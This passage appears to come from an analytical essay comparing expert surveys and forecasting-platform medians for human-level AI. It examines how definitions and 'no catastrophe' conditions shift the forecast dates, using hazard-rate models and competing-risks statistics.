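The former employee suggests that AI Impacts ask the same people about both targets, and check whether respondents who happened to get difficult sample tasks gave later dates for HLMI than those who got easy ones. A difference would show that the sample tasks affect how people interpret "every task".

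These results bear on Kruel's question because his four fields can be read either as tasks or as jobs. "As good as humans at mathematics" could mean proving theorems or doing the whole job of a mathematician. In 2023, the 50% date for routinely finding and proving theorems good enough for top journals was 22 years away, only about two years before the date for HLMI. When respondents named the occupations they thought would be last to be automated, computer and mathematical work was the most common category, with 91 answers, followed by the life, physical and social sciences, with 77. AI researchers may overrate the difficulty of their own profession, and they had just been thinking about it. But if their answers reflect what they believed, they expected the loose target to be reached near the end of automation, which would make it only slightly easier than full AGI.

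### The gap in four surveys

The gap between tasks and occupations has appeared in every round of the AI Impacts survey. In the fourth round, the 50% date was 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for all occupations. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, of which 1,580 remained after it removed people invited by mistake. The Hungarian financial news site Portfolio describes the method and main results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

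| Survey | HLMI, 50% date | All occupations, 50% date | Gap in years | Wait for occupations ÷ wait for HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 4.1 |

All eight dates record what researchers believed when they were surveyed, and even the most recent answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. Portfolio adds that the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used to find researchers.

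The gap in years has shrunk since 2022, but only because both dates have moved closer to the present. In 2016, respondents thought full automation would take 2.7 times as long as HLMI. By 2024, they thought it would take about four times as long. We would expect this ratio to fall if researchers were gradually realizing that the two questions describe nearly the same thing.

The dates for occupations are much less reliable than those for tasks. Only 97 people answered the question in 2016 and 202 in 2022, so the 26-year jump between those surveys may be mostly due to chance. The typical answers are also suspiciously round. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports medians of 50, 100 and 200 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of full automation.

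Averaging is another problem. Adamczewski found that in 2080 and 2100, many respondents' fitted curves for full automation were close to 0% and many others were close to 100%. An average of 50% in such a group doesn't describe a typical member, and it can move a long way if a few people change their minds. When he repeated the standard analysis for occupations, he got 2110 for a 50% chance and 2843 for an 80% chance. The curves also have to reach 100% eventually, so they can't represent someone who thinks full automation might never happen. In 2023, AI Impacts entered an answer of "never" as 100 million years. The former employee takes 2116 to mean roughly "maybe never", which is probably the most sensible reading.

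Most people who cite the survey leave out the later date. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results. Seven gave a date for either target, of which six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, AI Impacts also led with the HLMI date, 2059 (later corrected to 2060), and admitted that it was "biasedly" leaving out the data on full automation.

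To prevent this kind of selection, Adamczewski proposes treating the two questions as one and pooling the answers. Weighting them equally and using the median instead of the average gives a 50% date of 2073 for the 2023 survey. He prefers to quote a range, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He is right that people will quote a single number whatever the researchers do, and that the HLMI date alone makes the field look more confident of early arrival than it was. But if one group was thinking of short, well-defined tasks and the other of whole careers, 2073 is neither group's forecast, and quoting both dates takes only a few more words.

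### Comparisons across surveys

The definition in the AI Impacts surveys derives from one that is easier to meet. In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled four groups for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016): participants at two conferences, members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most cited authors in AI. They defined HLMI as a machine that can do the work of "most human professions", and do it "at least as well" as an ordinary person. Grace and her colleagues later changed "most" to "every" and "at least as well" to "better", and also required the machine to be cheaper.

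The overall median for a 50% chance in Müller and Bostrom's poll was 2040, from 170 respondents. In 2016, the stricter definition gave 2061. Both questions assumed no major disruption to science, but the 21-year difference can't be confidently attributed to the definition alone, because the question format and the respondents also differed. Müller and Bostrom used only the fixed-probabilities format, which tends to give earlier dates, and the largest of their four groups came from conferences on AGI. The median among the most cited authors, the group closest to the people AI Impacts surveyed, was 2050. Using that date cuts the difference to 11 years, before any allowance for the format.

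The later surveys give even more reason for caution. In 2023, when asked in the same format as Müller and Bostrom's survey, respondents gave a median of 20 years, or 2043, for a 50% chance of the stricter HLMI. That was within three years of the date for Müller and Bostrom's much easier target, because a decade of progress had changed people's minds.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler, Anderljung and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that gave two groups of researchers different definitions, so the gap between their forecasts may not be due to the definitions alone. New respondents were asked about "human-level machine intelligence", which requires machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Researchers who had taken part in 2016 were given the older "high-level" definition, which covers every task and also requires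 machines to do the work at lower cost. The new respondents gave a 50% chance of reaching the easier target by 2060, while the returning respondents gave the same chance of reaching the harder one by 2076.

The 16-year gap between those dates can't be attributed to the definition, because the two samples contain different people. The returning respondents had agreed to answer twice, and nobody knows what they would have said about the easier target. They had also put the "high-level" target at 2062 when asked in 2016, so their forecast moved by 14 years even though the definition stayed the same.

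Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between the 2060 date and the 2016 results, and took this as a sign that forecasts were stable. But the easier definition may have hidden a shift toward later dates. If the new respondents shared the returning group's growing pessimism, the stricter question would have produced a later date than in 2016. AI Impacts says in *2022 expert survey on progress in ai* that much of the 2019 data isn't directly comparable with its own, because the definitions were altered and framing effects in these surveys are large.

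### Paired targets from the same forecasters

Metaculus has two long-running questions about general AI, and each lists tests that one unified system must be able to pass.

| | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A text-based Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
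| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on sentences whose pronouns take common sense to interpret; the 75th percentile in the mathematics part of the SAT, a US college entrance exam | An average of 90% across a broad set of exam subjects, with at least 75% in each |
| Skill | Learning the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from under 100 hours of play | Solving 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
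| Physical work | None | Assembling a complicated model car from its instructions |

In late July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed a median of August 2028 for the weaker target, from around 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the stronger one, from around 1,900. Many of them probably answered both questions, and all could see the same news, so the four-year gap should mostly reflect the difference in the tests. Neither target is a good substitute for loosely human-level AI. A system could pass every test for the weaker target and still be useless to a working scientist, and the stronger target requires a robotic skill that Kruel's wording doesn't mention.

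In 2025 Shane Legg distinguished "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do, from "full AGI", which can do everything human minds can, including the work of exceptional scientists and composers. He gave minimal AGI an even chance by 2028 and thought full AGI would follow some years later. His answer to Kruel in 2011 was also 2028, but the target had no definition then. It's impossible to say how much his forecast has changed without knowing which kind of AGI he had in mind in 2011.

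In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the same people gave very different forecasts for two definitions of advanced AI. Participants included superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. The median superforecaster put the chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed at 1% by 2030, about 21% by 2050 and about 75% by 2100. Some researchers prefer to define transformative AI by its economic effect, for instance as growth in world output of more than 15% in a single year. The superforecasters put the chance of such growth by 2100 at only a few per cent.

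These answers are compatible. A philosopher could recognise a machine as generally intelligent while regulation, scarce materials or slow construction kept economic growth in single figures. But someone reporting the tournament under the heading "When will advanced AI arrive?" could give either a date well before 2100 or no date at all.

The participants may also have been sensitive to wording unrelated to definitions. Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which Ezra Karger and others varied how they asked college graduates to estimate the existential risk from AI. People who first saw examples of the odds of very unlikely events gave much lower estimates, and the answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude. Experts with quantitative training would presumably vary less, but their answers in the AI Impacts surveys varied too.

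### The medians side by side

The next table includes the Oxford poll and Kruel's interviews for comparison. The rows before 2025 record what people believed before the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 existed.

| Target | Condition | Date of survey | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually all cognitive tasks (Oxford poll) | No global catastrophe halts progress | January 2011 | 2050 |
| Mixed, from undefined "human-level" to the loose target (Kruel) | No global catastrophe; in most versions, also beneficial development | 2011–2012 | 2035 |
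| Most professions, as well as a typical human (Müller and Bostrom) | No major negative disruption to science | 2012–2013 | 2040 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI (tournament superforecasters) | None | 2022 | Between 2050 and 2100 |
| Every task, better and more cheaply (AI Impacts) | No major negative disruption to science | October 2023; December 2024 | 2047; 2042 |
| Every occupation, better and more cheaply (AI Impacts) | None stated | October 2023; December 2024 | 2116; 2098 |
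| Minimal AGI (Legg) | None stated | 2025 | 2028 |
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | None | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| First general AI system (Metaculus) | None | July 2026 | October 2032 |

The last column can't be used to rank the targets by difficulty. The Oxford audience gave a later date for virtually all cognitive tasks than AI Impacts' respondents later gave for every task, even though the second target includes physical tasks and can't be easier. The Oxford audience answered twelve years earlier, and opinion can change a lot in much less time. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier with the definition unchanged.

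Only rows that share a source and a date are much use for comparing definitions. In those rows, the stricter definition adds about four years on Metaculus and 56 in AI Impacts' latest survey. The two sources are closer when we compare the ratios of waiting times. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected to wait about two years for the easier target and six for the harder one, three times as long. AI Impacts' respondents expected full automation to take about four times as long as HLMI. Two pairs are far too few to establish a rule, and the similarity could easily be a coincidence. Still, forecasters would produce this pattern if they were uncertain by a factor of several about how hard the remaining problems are. The gap in years between definitions would then shrink as the easier target comes closer.

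The definition still seems to matter in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median forecast of 2050 from an expert panel surveyed in April and May 2026. The panel was forecasting a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and the median counts only futures in which AGI arrives before 2100. It is eighteen years later than the forecast for the stronger Metaculus target, though the two groups of forecasters differ as well as the definitions.

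No row gives a date for the loose target itself. Kruel's row comes closest, but it mixes several questions. A reader could estimate a current date by starting from the Metaculus pair and adjusting for the science they leave out and the robot the target doesn't require, but would have to guess how much to adjust.

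## What the no-catastrophe condition does to the median

Some of the forecasts compared above assume that no catastrophe interrupts AI research, and others allow for one. Changing that assumption can move a median date by a few days or by decades, or leave a forecaster with no median date.

### A race between AI and catastrophe

The hazard rate of an event is the probability per year that it happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. McKnight (2017), in lecture slides on survival analysis, gives the example of the death rate at a particular age, which is calculated only among people who have lived to that age.

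Suppose AI arrives at a constant hazard rate *a*. The probability that it has arrived within *t* years is then 1 − e^(−*at*), which reaches 50% when *t* equals ln 2 (about 0.693) divided by *a*. If a forecaster's catastrophe-free median is 25 years away, *a* must be about 2.8% a year.

Now add a catastrophe that would end AI research for good, with a constant hazard rate *h*, and assume that the two events are independent. The probability that neither has happened after *s* years is e^(−*as*) × e^(−*hs*), which is e^(−(*a*+*h*)*s*). AI can arrive first in the next instant, d*s*, only if neither has happened so far, so the probability of that is *a* e^(−(*a*+*h*)*s*) d*s*. Adding up these instants from now until year *t* gives the all-things-considered probability:

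P(AI by *t*) = *a*/(*a* + *h*) × (1 − e^(−(*a*+*h*)*t*))

The part in brackets is the probability that AI or a catastrophe has happened by year *t*. The fraction in front is the probability that AI comes first, which is also the probability that AI ever arrives, since one or the other is bound to happen eventually. Setting the formula equal to one half and solving for *t* gives a median of ln(2*a*/(*a* − *h*)) / (*a* + *h*).

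These are the results for a catastrophe-free median of 25 years:

| Catastrophe rate *h*, per year | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Chance that AI ever arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8 | 25 | 83 | 100% |
| 0.2% | 3.8 | 26 | 113 | 93% |
| 0.5% | 3.8 | 27 | never | 85% |
| 1% | 3.9 | 30 | never | 73% |
| 2% | 4.0 | 41 | never | 58% |
| 2.8% (equal to *a*) | 4.0 | never | never | 50% |

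If the risk of catastrophe is 1% a year, there is a 22% chance of one within 25 years, but the probability of AI by then falls only from 50% to 45%. This is because in most futures with a catastrophe in that period, AI either arrives first or would have arrived after year 25 anyway. The probability of AI then rises by about one percentage point a year, so it takes roughly five more years to reach 50%. At 2% a year, the probability at year 25 is lower and rises more slowly afterwards, so the median moves 16 years later. When *h* equals *a*, AI and catastrophe are equally likely to come first, and the probability of AI approaches 50% without reaching it.

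When *h* is much smaller than *a*, the delay is roughly 0.64 × *h* × *m*², where *m* is the catastrophe-free median in years. Because the delay grows with the square of *m*, it is much longer for distant forecasts than for near ones. With a catastrophe-free median of five years, a hazard of 1% a year adds about two months.

The condition has therefore become less important as medians have moved closer. In 2011, the Oxford poll's median of 2050 was 39 years away. Someone who agreed with that median and put the risk of catastrophe at 1% a year should have given a date about 16 years later without the condition. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected the weaker of their targets to be met in two years. At the same risk, dropping the condition would make that date about ten days later.

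### The early and late dates

The date by which AI has a 10% chance of arriving hardly moves, because a catastrophe has little time to happen before then. Even a 2% hazard delays that date by only about two months.

The 90% date is much more sensitive to the risk of catastrophe. It exists only if AI has a better than 90% chance of ever arriving, which requires *h* to be less than a ninth of *a*. If the catastrophe-free median is 25 years, *h* must be below about 0.31% a year. So two people who agree about the technology, but disagree about whether the question excludes catastrophes, should give nearly the same 10% date, but the one who excludes catastrophes might give a 90% date of 2109 while the other might answer "never".

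The no-catastrophe condition affects how we read older surveys such as the Oxford poll, whose median 90% date was 2150. A respondent could give that date as an unconditional forecast only if they put the total risk of a halting catastrophe over the next 139 years below 10%. Respondents who thought the risk was higher needed the condition to give any 90% date. If some respondents ignored it and others didn't, the late dates mix conditional and unconditional forecasts, though the early dates are probably fine.

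### Catastrophes that delay AI

A war or depression might stop AI research for years without ending it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a disruption happens at the very start and adds 30 years to the wait. After more than 30 years, the probability of AI is

0.8 × (1 − e^(−*at*)) + 0.2 × (1 − e^(−*a*(*t*−30)))

With the same *a* as before, this reaches 50% after about 33 years. By then AI has arrived in 60% of the undisrupted futures but only 9% of the disrupted ones.

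A 20% chance of a 30-year delay moves the mean arrival time by six years and the median by eight. If the disruption were permanent, the median would be about 35 years, only two years later than with the 30-year delay. The 30-year delay moves the date by which AI has a 90% chance of having arrived from 83 years to 91. With a permanent halt there would be no such date, because AI could arrive in at most 80% of futures.

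How long the disruption lasts matters too. With the 1% annual hazard used in the table, the median is about 27 years if each catastrophe stops research for ten years, compared with 30 if it stops research for good. If each catastrophe stops research for 30 years, the median is also 30, because any halt that began before the median date would still be in effect then or would have only just ended.

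Whether an interruption halts progress or only delays it depends on the forecaster's timeline. If a forecaster expects AI in five years, a ten-year interruption would affect the median about as much as the end of civilisation would, but it would be a minor setback for someone who expects AI in a century.

### Three conditions that give different medians

A forecaster can exclude catastrophes in more than one way, and the choice affects the median. Under Kruel's wording, the risk of a halting catastrophe is zero, so *h* drops out of the model and the median stays at 25 years. Another approach is to keep the risk but count only the futures in which AI arrives before a catastrophe. With *h* at 1%, this gives a median of about 18 years.

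Suppose a catastrophe occurs in year 50 in two possible futures, with AI due in year 10 in one and year 60 in the other. Setting the risk of catastrophe to zero keeps both arrival dates. Counting only futures in which AI comes first removes the second. Because a later arrival leaves more time for a catastrophe to happen first, this counting method removes late arrivals much more often than early ones, so the remaining dates tend to be early.

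Counting only the futures in which AI arrives before a catastrophe means dividing the formula by *a*/(*a* + *h*), the probability that it does. The result is 1 − e^(−(*a*+*h*)*t*), which has a median of ln 2/(*a* + *h*), so a higher *h* makes the median earlier. When *h* is 2% a year, the median is under 15 years. A reader who mistook this for a catastrophe-free forecast would conclude that a higher risk of catastrophe speeds up AI research.

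Discarding futures, as Kruel's formal restatement suggests, can still produce the catastrophe-free curve, but one has to do it separately for every year. To find the probability of AI by year 25, one discards every future with a catastrophe before year 25, including those in which AI had already arrived. For year 26, one starts again with all the futures. If AI and catastrophe are independent, this gives 1 − e^(−*at*), just as setting the risk to zero does.

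Medical researchers face the same choice when one event, called a competing risk, prevents another. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty register data* gives the example of five patients with hip replacements. Three need another operation on the joint, and two die without needing one. Only 60% have a second operation, but the usual statistical method puts the risk at 100% because it assumes that the two who died would also have needed one.

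*Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* describes the higher kind of figure as the probability "in an ideal world where the other types of events do not exist". A catastrophe-free forecast is the same kind of figure. An engineer comparing hip joints might reasonably want one, since a patient's death from pneumonia isn't evidence about the joint. But *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data* warns that such a figure overestimates how often the event will actually happen, whether or not the competing events are independent. To estimate the actual frequency, researchers use the cumulative incidence, which *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* defines as the probability that the event, and no competing event, happens by a given time. The all-things-considered forecast is very similar, though it also counts futures in which a catastrophe follows AI.

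A forecaster can also count only the futures in which AI arrives by a fixed date, such as 2100. This makes the median earlier even if catastrophes are impossible, because it discards every later arrival. If the catastrophe-free median is 25 years and the cutoff is 75 years away, AI arrives in time in 87.5% of futures, and half of those arrivals come within about 21 years.

| What the forecaster does | Median if *h* = 0 | Median if *h* = 1% | Median if *h* = 2% |
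|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the catastrophe risk to zero | 25 years | 25 years | 25 years |
| Includes everything | 25 years | 30 years | 41 years |
| Counts only futures where AI arrives before a catastrophe | 25 years | 18 years | 15 years |
| Counts only futures where AI arrives within 75 years | 25 − 4 = 21 years | 17 years | 14 years |

Someone with one set of beliefs, including a 2% hazard, could therefore truthfully report a median of 14, 15, 25 or 41 years.

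### An expert panel's median of 2050

The 2050 median from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel depends on a fixed date of this kind. The Institute asked panelists for the probability that more than half of them will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then for the year they would expect this if it happens. To count as AGI, a system must be commercially available, cost no more to run than five times the equivalent human labour, and outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

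The median expert put the chance of this happening before 2100 at 80%. Assuming it does happen, the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047.

Multiplying each conditional probability by 0.8 accounts for the 20% chance that a catastrophe halts progress. The experts' chance of agreed AGI is then about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. A straight line between the last two points reaches 50% in about 2057. Reporting that the experts see an even chance of AGI by 2050 therefore overstates their forecast by ten percentage points and puts the median about seven years too early.

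Multiplying the medians is only approximate, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Three imaginary experts show how far off it can be:

| | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050, all things considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| Expert B | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Expert C | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 25% |

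The first two medians multiply to 40%, but the median of the experts' own products is 25%. With other answers, the product of the medians could be too low instead. If ranking the experts by the chance they gave AGI of arriving put them in the same order as ranking them by how soon they expected it, the same expert would be the median each time, and multiplying the medians would give the exact answer. That is probably closer to the truth, since someone who thinks the remaining problems are easy has reason to give both a high probability and an early date. The proper method is to multiply each panelist's answers first and then take the median.

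The panelists seem to take their time: *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey in the first three rounds. Even so, their 80% may reflect doubts about the panel as well as about AI. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises an earlier item, in which panelists estimated what percentage of the panel in 2030 would say that progress had been rapid. The survey's report wrongly treated these estimates as the probability of rapid progress. The AGI question avoids that mistake because panelists give a probability. But it is the probability of a majority opinion, and panelists could be slow to recognise AGI or could disagree about whether a system meets the definition.

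The Institute's account of the results mentions no instruction about catastrophes, so the missing 20% presumably covers catastrophes as well as bans, unsolved technical problems and panelists' reluctance to accept that AGI will arrive. These figures don't give an exact catastrophe-free median, but it should lie between 2050 and about 2057. It can't be later than the all-things-considered median of about 2057, because removing obstacles can only make AI more likely by a given year. If catastrophes are independent of AI progress, it also can't be earlier than the conditional median of 2050, which leaves out every future without AGI.

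The no-catastrophe condition probably moves the median only slightly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 15% chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, a catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. That is about 0.2% a year. A risk that small would move a median three decades away by only about a year, and some of those catastrophes wouldn't stop AI research.

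### The Uncertain Future

Most surveys ask for one timeline and leave respondents to decide how to account for catastrophes. *The Uncertain Future*, an early web application, asked about AI and catastrophe separately and combined the answers. According to its project notes, the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed most of the application in the summer of 2008. The institute announced its release in December 2009.

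In *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) split the question up because people tend to imagine the future as one detailed story and become too confident in it. Many users who entered a probability distribution for each part found that their main story had less than half of the total probability. Splitting the question also shows where two people disagree. An all-things-considered median of 30 years could come from someone who expects AI in 25 years and sees a 1% hazard of catastrophe, or from someone who expects it in 30 and isn't worried about catastrophes at all.

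According to The Uncertain Future's *Visualizing "The Future According to You"*, the application broke the timeline into four questions:

- whether human-level AI is possible in principle,
- how long it would take under "business as usual",
- what happens if a nuclear or other catastrophe interrupts research,
- what happens if future methods of boosting human brains speed it up.

The "business as usual" baseline excluded catastrophes, but it also excluded brain-boosting, so it was not simply a best case. Like the loose target, the one in The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* allows uneven abilities. Human-level AI may be better than people at brute-force computation and worse at whimsy or personal charm, but it must still be generally intelligent.

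The application didn't assume a constant catastrophe rate. As *A8 Math*, one of its help pages, explains, users chose a typical rate and a degree of uncertainty for 2010, and again for 2070. The program drew a straight line between the two on a logarithmic scale. It also gave the world a "disaster-proneness" *z*, drawn once from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and kept it fixed throughout. If μ(*t*) and σ(*t*) are the user's mean and standard deviation for year *t*, the logarithm of the hazard rate is, up to a constant,

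μ(*t*) + σ(*t*) × *z*

For example, a mean of 6, a standard deviation of 2 and a disaster-proneness of 0.5 give 7. The program added up the resulting rates over time, converted the total into a probability that a disaster had happened, and averaged over all values of *z*. It did this once for nuclear war and once for every other kind of disaster.

Fixing *z* is a good way to represent ignorance. Suppose a user thinks the true hazard is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9% a year. The average is 1%, but the chance of a disaster within 50 years is 33%, compared with 39% for a known 1% hazard, because each year without a disaster makes the lower hazard more likely. In the 25-year example, this uncertainty makes the AI median only about six months earlier than it would be with a known 1% hazard.

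The AI timeline was a separate calculation that measured progress in "research years" instead of calendar years. In *A9 Math*'s example, AI that would have arrived in 2060 arrives in 2050 if smarter scientists have done ten extra years' worth of work by then. A catastrophe that only delayed research could have been modeled the same way, as calendar years with few research years in them, but *A9 Math* includes only speed-ups. The Uncertain Future's *How your answers were used to produce the timeline above* suggests that catastrophes could also change this timeline, but the formulas don't support that. The AI graph therefore seems to be a forecast that assumes no catastrophe, with the effect of intelligence enhancement added.

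For its last graph, the application combined the two curves. *A10 Math* writes P8 for the probability that a disaster has happened by a given year and P9 for the probability that AI exists, and calculates

P8 + P9 − P8 × P9

Adding the probabilities of AI and catastrophe, then subtracting their product to avoid counting futures with both twice, gives the probability that at least one has happened, so the result isn't an AI forecast. Suppose the median for AI is 25 years if no catastrophe halts progress, and the risk of catastrophe is 1% a year. After 25 years, the probability is 50% for AI and 22% for catastrophe, and the combined probability is 61%. In the same model, there is a 45% chance that AI has come first and a 16% chance that a catastrophe has.

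A user could still have worked out the all-things-considered AI forecast from the two curves by multiplying each year's increase in P9 by the probability that no disaster has happened yet (1 − P8) and adding up the results. This works for curves of any shape as long as AI and catastrophe are independent, so it is more useful in practice than the formula with constant rates.

### Where constant rates and independence fail

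A constant hazard rate poorly describes what most people believe about AI. It makes the next year the most likely year of arrival, and with a 25-year median it implies a 10% chance of arrival in under four years. The Oxford poll's median dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance were 17, 39 and 139 years away, so its respondents gave the near future much less weight than a constant hazard rate would.

How much the condition moves the median depends heavily on the shape of the forecast. Someone certain that AI would arrive in exactly 25 years without a catastrophe would still have a median of 25 years under a 2% hazard, because research has a 61% chance of surviving that long. The constant-rate model gives 41 years. The certain forecaster's median stays at 25 years until the hazard reaches 2.8%, when the chance that AI ever arrives falls below 50% and there is no median. Most real forecasters are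 somewhere between the two. For those with narrow distributions, the condition affects the chance that AI ever arrives much more than the median date.

The independence assumption is harder to fix, because the same facts about the world can affect both AI and catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster is unsure whether AI is easy, with a catastrophe-free median of 12.5 years, or hard, with a median of about 60. If the two are equally likely, the overall catastrophe-free median is again 25 years. With a 1% hazard in both cases, the all-things-considered median is about 31 years. If the easy world has a 2% hazard, perhaps because fast progress comes with an arms race, and the hard world has none, the median is 34 years. With the hazards reversed, it is 28 years. The average hazard is 1% each time, so the six-year difference between the last two medians comes from the link between speed and danger. Catastrophes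 also add six years to the median in the independent case.

The Uncertain Future describes this weakness in its own model. If all technologies could together progress faster or slower than the user expects, very early AI and long stagnation are both more likely than the program showed. The model also assumed that smarter scientists would speed up AI research without affecting the risk of disaster, which is hard to believe if some of them work on biological weapons.

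AI may also change the risk directly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of risks, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 10% if AI progress by 2030 is rapid, and 2% if it is slow. These experts evidently think the risk of catastrophe depends on how AI progresses.

Data can't settle how strong the dependence is, even in medicine, where there are thousands of cases. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* points out that when a patient dies of a relapse, nobody can observe when the treatment would have killed them. It calls the assumption of independence "untestable and unjustifiable". Forecasters of AI have only one history to observe, and if a catastrophe ends AI research, they will never learn when human-level AI would have arrived.

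Conditioning on "no catastrophe" without saying what the catastrophe would have to halt also excludes futures in which AI arrives and then causes one. Suppose AI has a 50% chance of arriving within 25 years and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe as soon as it does, with no other risks. AI then arrives safely in 40% of futures, causes a catastrophe in 10% and doesn't arrive in 50%. Discarding the futures with a catastrophe lowers the probability of AI within 25 years to 40/90, or 44%, although no catastrophe delayed its arrival in any of these futures. Kruel's phrase "halts progress" avoids this problem as long as respondents take it to mean progress towards the target, because a catastrophe that follows AI can't have prevented it.

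## Which events the condition rules out

Kruel's respondents had to assume that "no global catastrophe halts progress". Read literally, this excludes only global catastrophes that stop AI research. The COVID-19 pandemic was a global catastrophe by most people's standards, but AI research continued, and OpenAI published its language model GPT-3 a few months after the first lockdowns. A forecast that follows the wording still has to allow for similar pandemics. A blockade of Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's most advanced chips, could set AI research back by years while killing few people, so it might halt progress without being what most people would call a global catastrophe.

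Kruel's later versions also assumed beneficial political and economic development, Legg assumed that "nothing crazy happens like a nuclear war", and the HLMI surveys assumed that science continues "without major negative disruption". *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) is more specific. It forecasts when an AI company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding work of the company's best engineer much faster and more cheaply. Its main forecast assumes no large-scale catastrophe (its examples are a solar flare, a pandemic and a nuclear war), no government or self-imposed slowdown, and no significant supply-chain disruption. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, adopted a shorter condition, that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible.

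In the table, "yes" means the forecaster assumes the event won't happen, and "no" means the forecast must allow for it. Many entries are judgement calls, because most of these conditions are only a few words long.

| Condition | Pandemic | War over chip supply | Depression | Ban | Voluntary pause | Disaster caused by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No global catastrophe halts progress | If it halts progress | If it is global and halts progress | Probably not | No | No | If it halts progress before the target |
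| The same, with beneficial political and economic development | If it halts progress or ruins the economy | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | If it halts progress or ruins the economy |
| Nothing crazy happens like a nuclear war | If extreme | If it escalates | Probably not | Unclear | Probably not | If extreme |
| Science continues without major negative disruption | If it seriously disrupts research | Probably | If severe | Unclear | Probably not | If it seriously disrupts research |
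| No large-scale catastrophe, slowdown or significant supply-chain disruption | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes | If large-scale |
| As fast as technically feasible | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

The older conditions deal fairly well with nuclear war but badly with deliberate restraint, because in 2011 few people expected governments or companies to slow AI down on purpose. Kruel's addition makes the problem worse. Someone who thinks advanced AI is dangerous could regard a ban as beneficial political development and allow for it in the forecast, while someone who thinks AI will cure diseases would regard it as harmful and assume it won't happen. They could give different dates even if they agreed about the technology and the chance of a ban.

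### The AI Futures Project's change of condition

Professional forecasters can also lose track of the condition on their own forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives dates for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August the AI Futures Project admitted that it hadn't been clear about whether these dates allowed for a government slowing AI down. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, but the forecasters hadn't thought much about such slowdowns, and some had explicitly assumed there would be none.

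The forecasters now assume no slowdown because they think this makes the forecast more informative than including guesses about the likelihood of various levels of slowdown. Their timelines became slightly shorter between April and August, but part of that change could come from the clearer condition.

The new condition rules out bans and pauses but leaves most other events unclear. "As fast as is technically feasible" can't mean with unlimited money, because the group's model includes trends in computing power and in the number of human researchers. A war that destroyed chip factories would reduce what is feasible, so on one reading the forecast should allow for it. But the group's example of what it excludes is government intervention, and it probably wasn't thinking about wars.

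The August update also contains forecasts labelled "all-things-considered". They still assume no slowdown, so they leave out bans and pauses, which an all-things-considered forecast would normally include. The adjustments mainly account for weaknesses in the model. Lifland lengthened his timeline to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. His co-author Brendan Halstead lowered the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from the model's 70% to 60%.

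In the 2025 forecasts, Lifland's two models gave median dates of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, and his all-things-considered median was 2030. Jurkovic's median moved from 2027 to 2028, and that of three forecasters from the company FutureSearch moved from 2032 to 2033. Lifland's two or three extra years seem to reflect mostly his distrust of the model, because in the August 2026 update he recalls pushing his date back to account for unknown unknowns in it. A reader could make a similar mistake here and attribute the difference to dropping the condition, because Lifland and Jurkovic describe the final figures as including influences such as geopolitics and macroeconomics.

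### Five ways to derail AI

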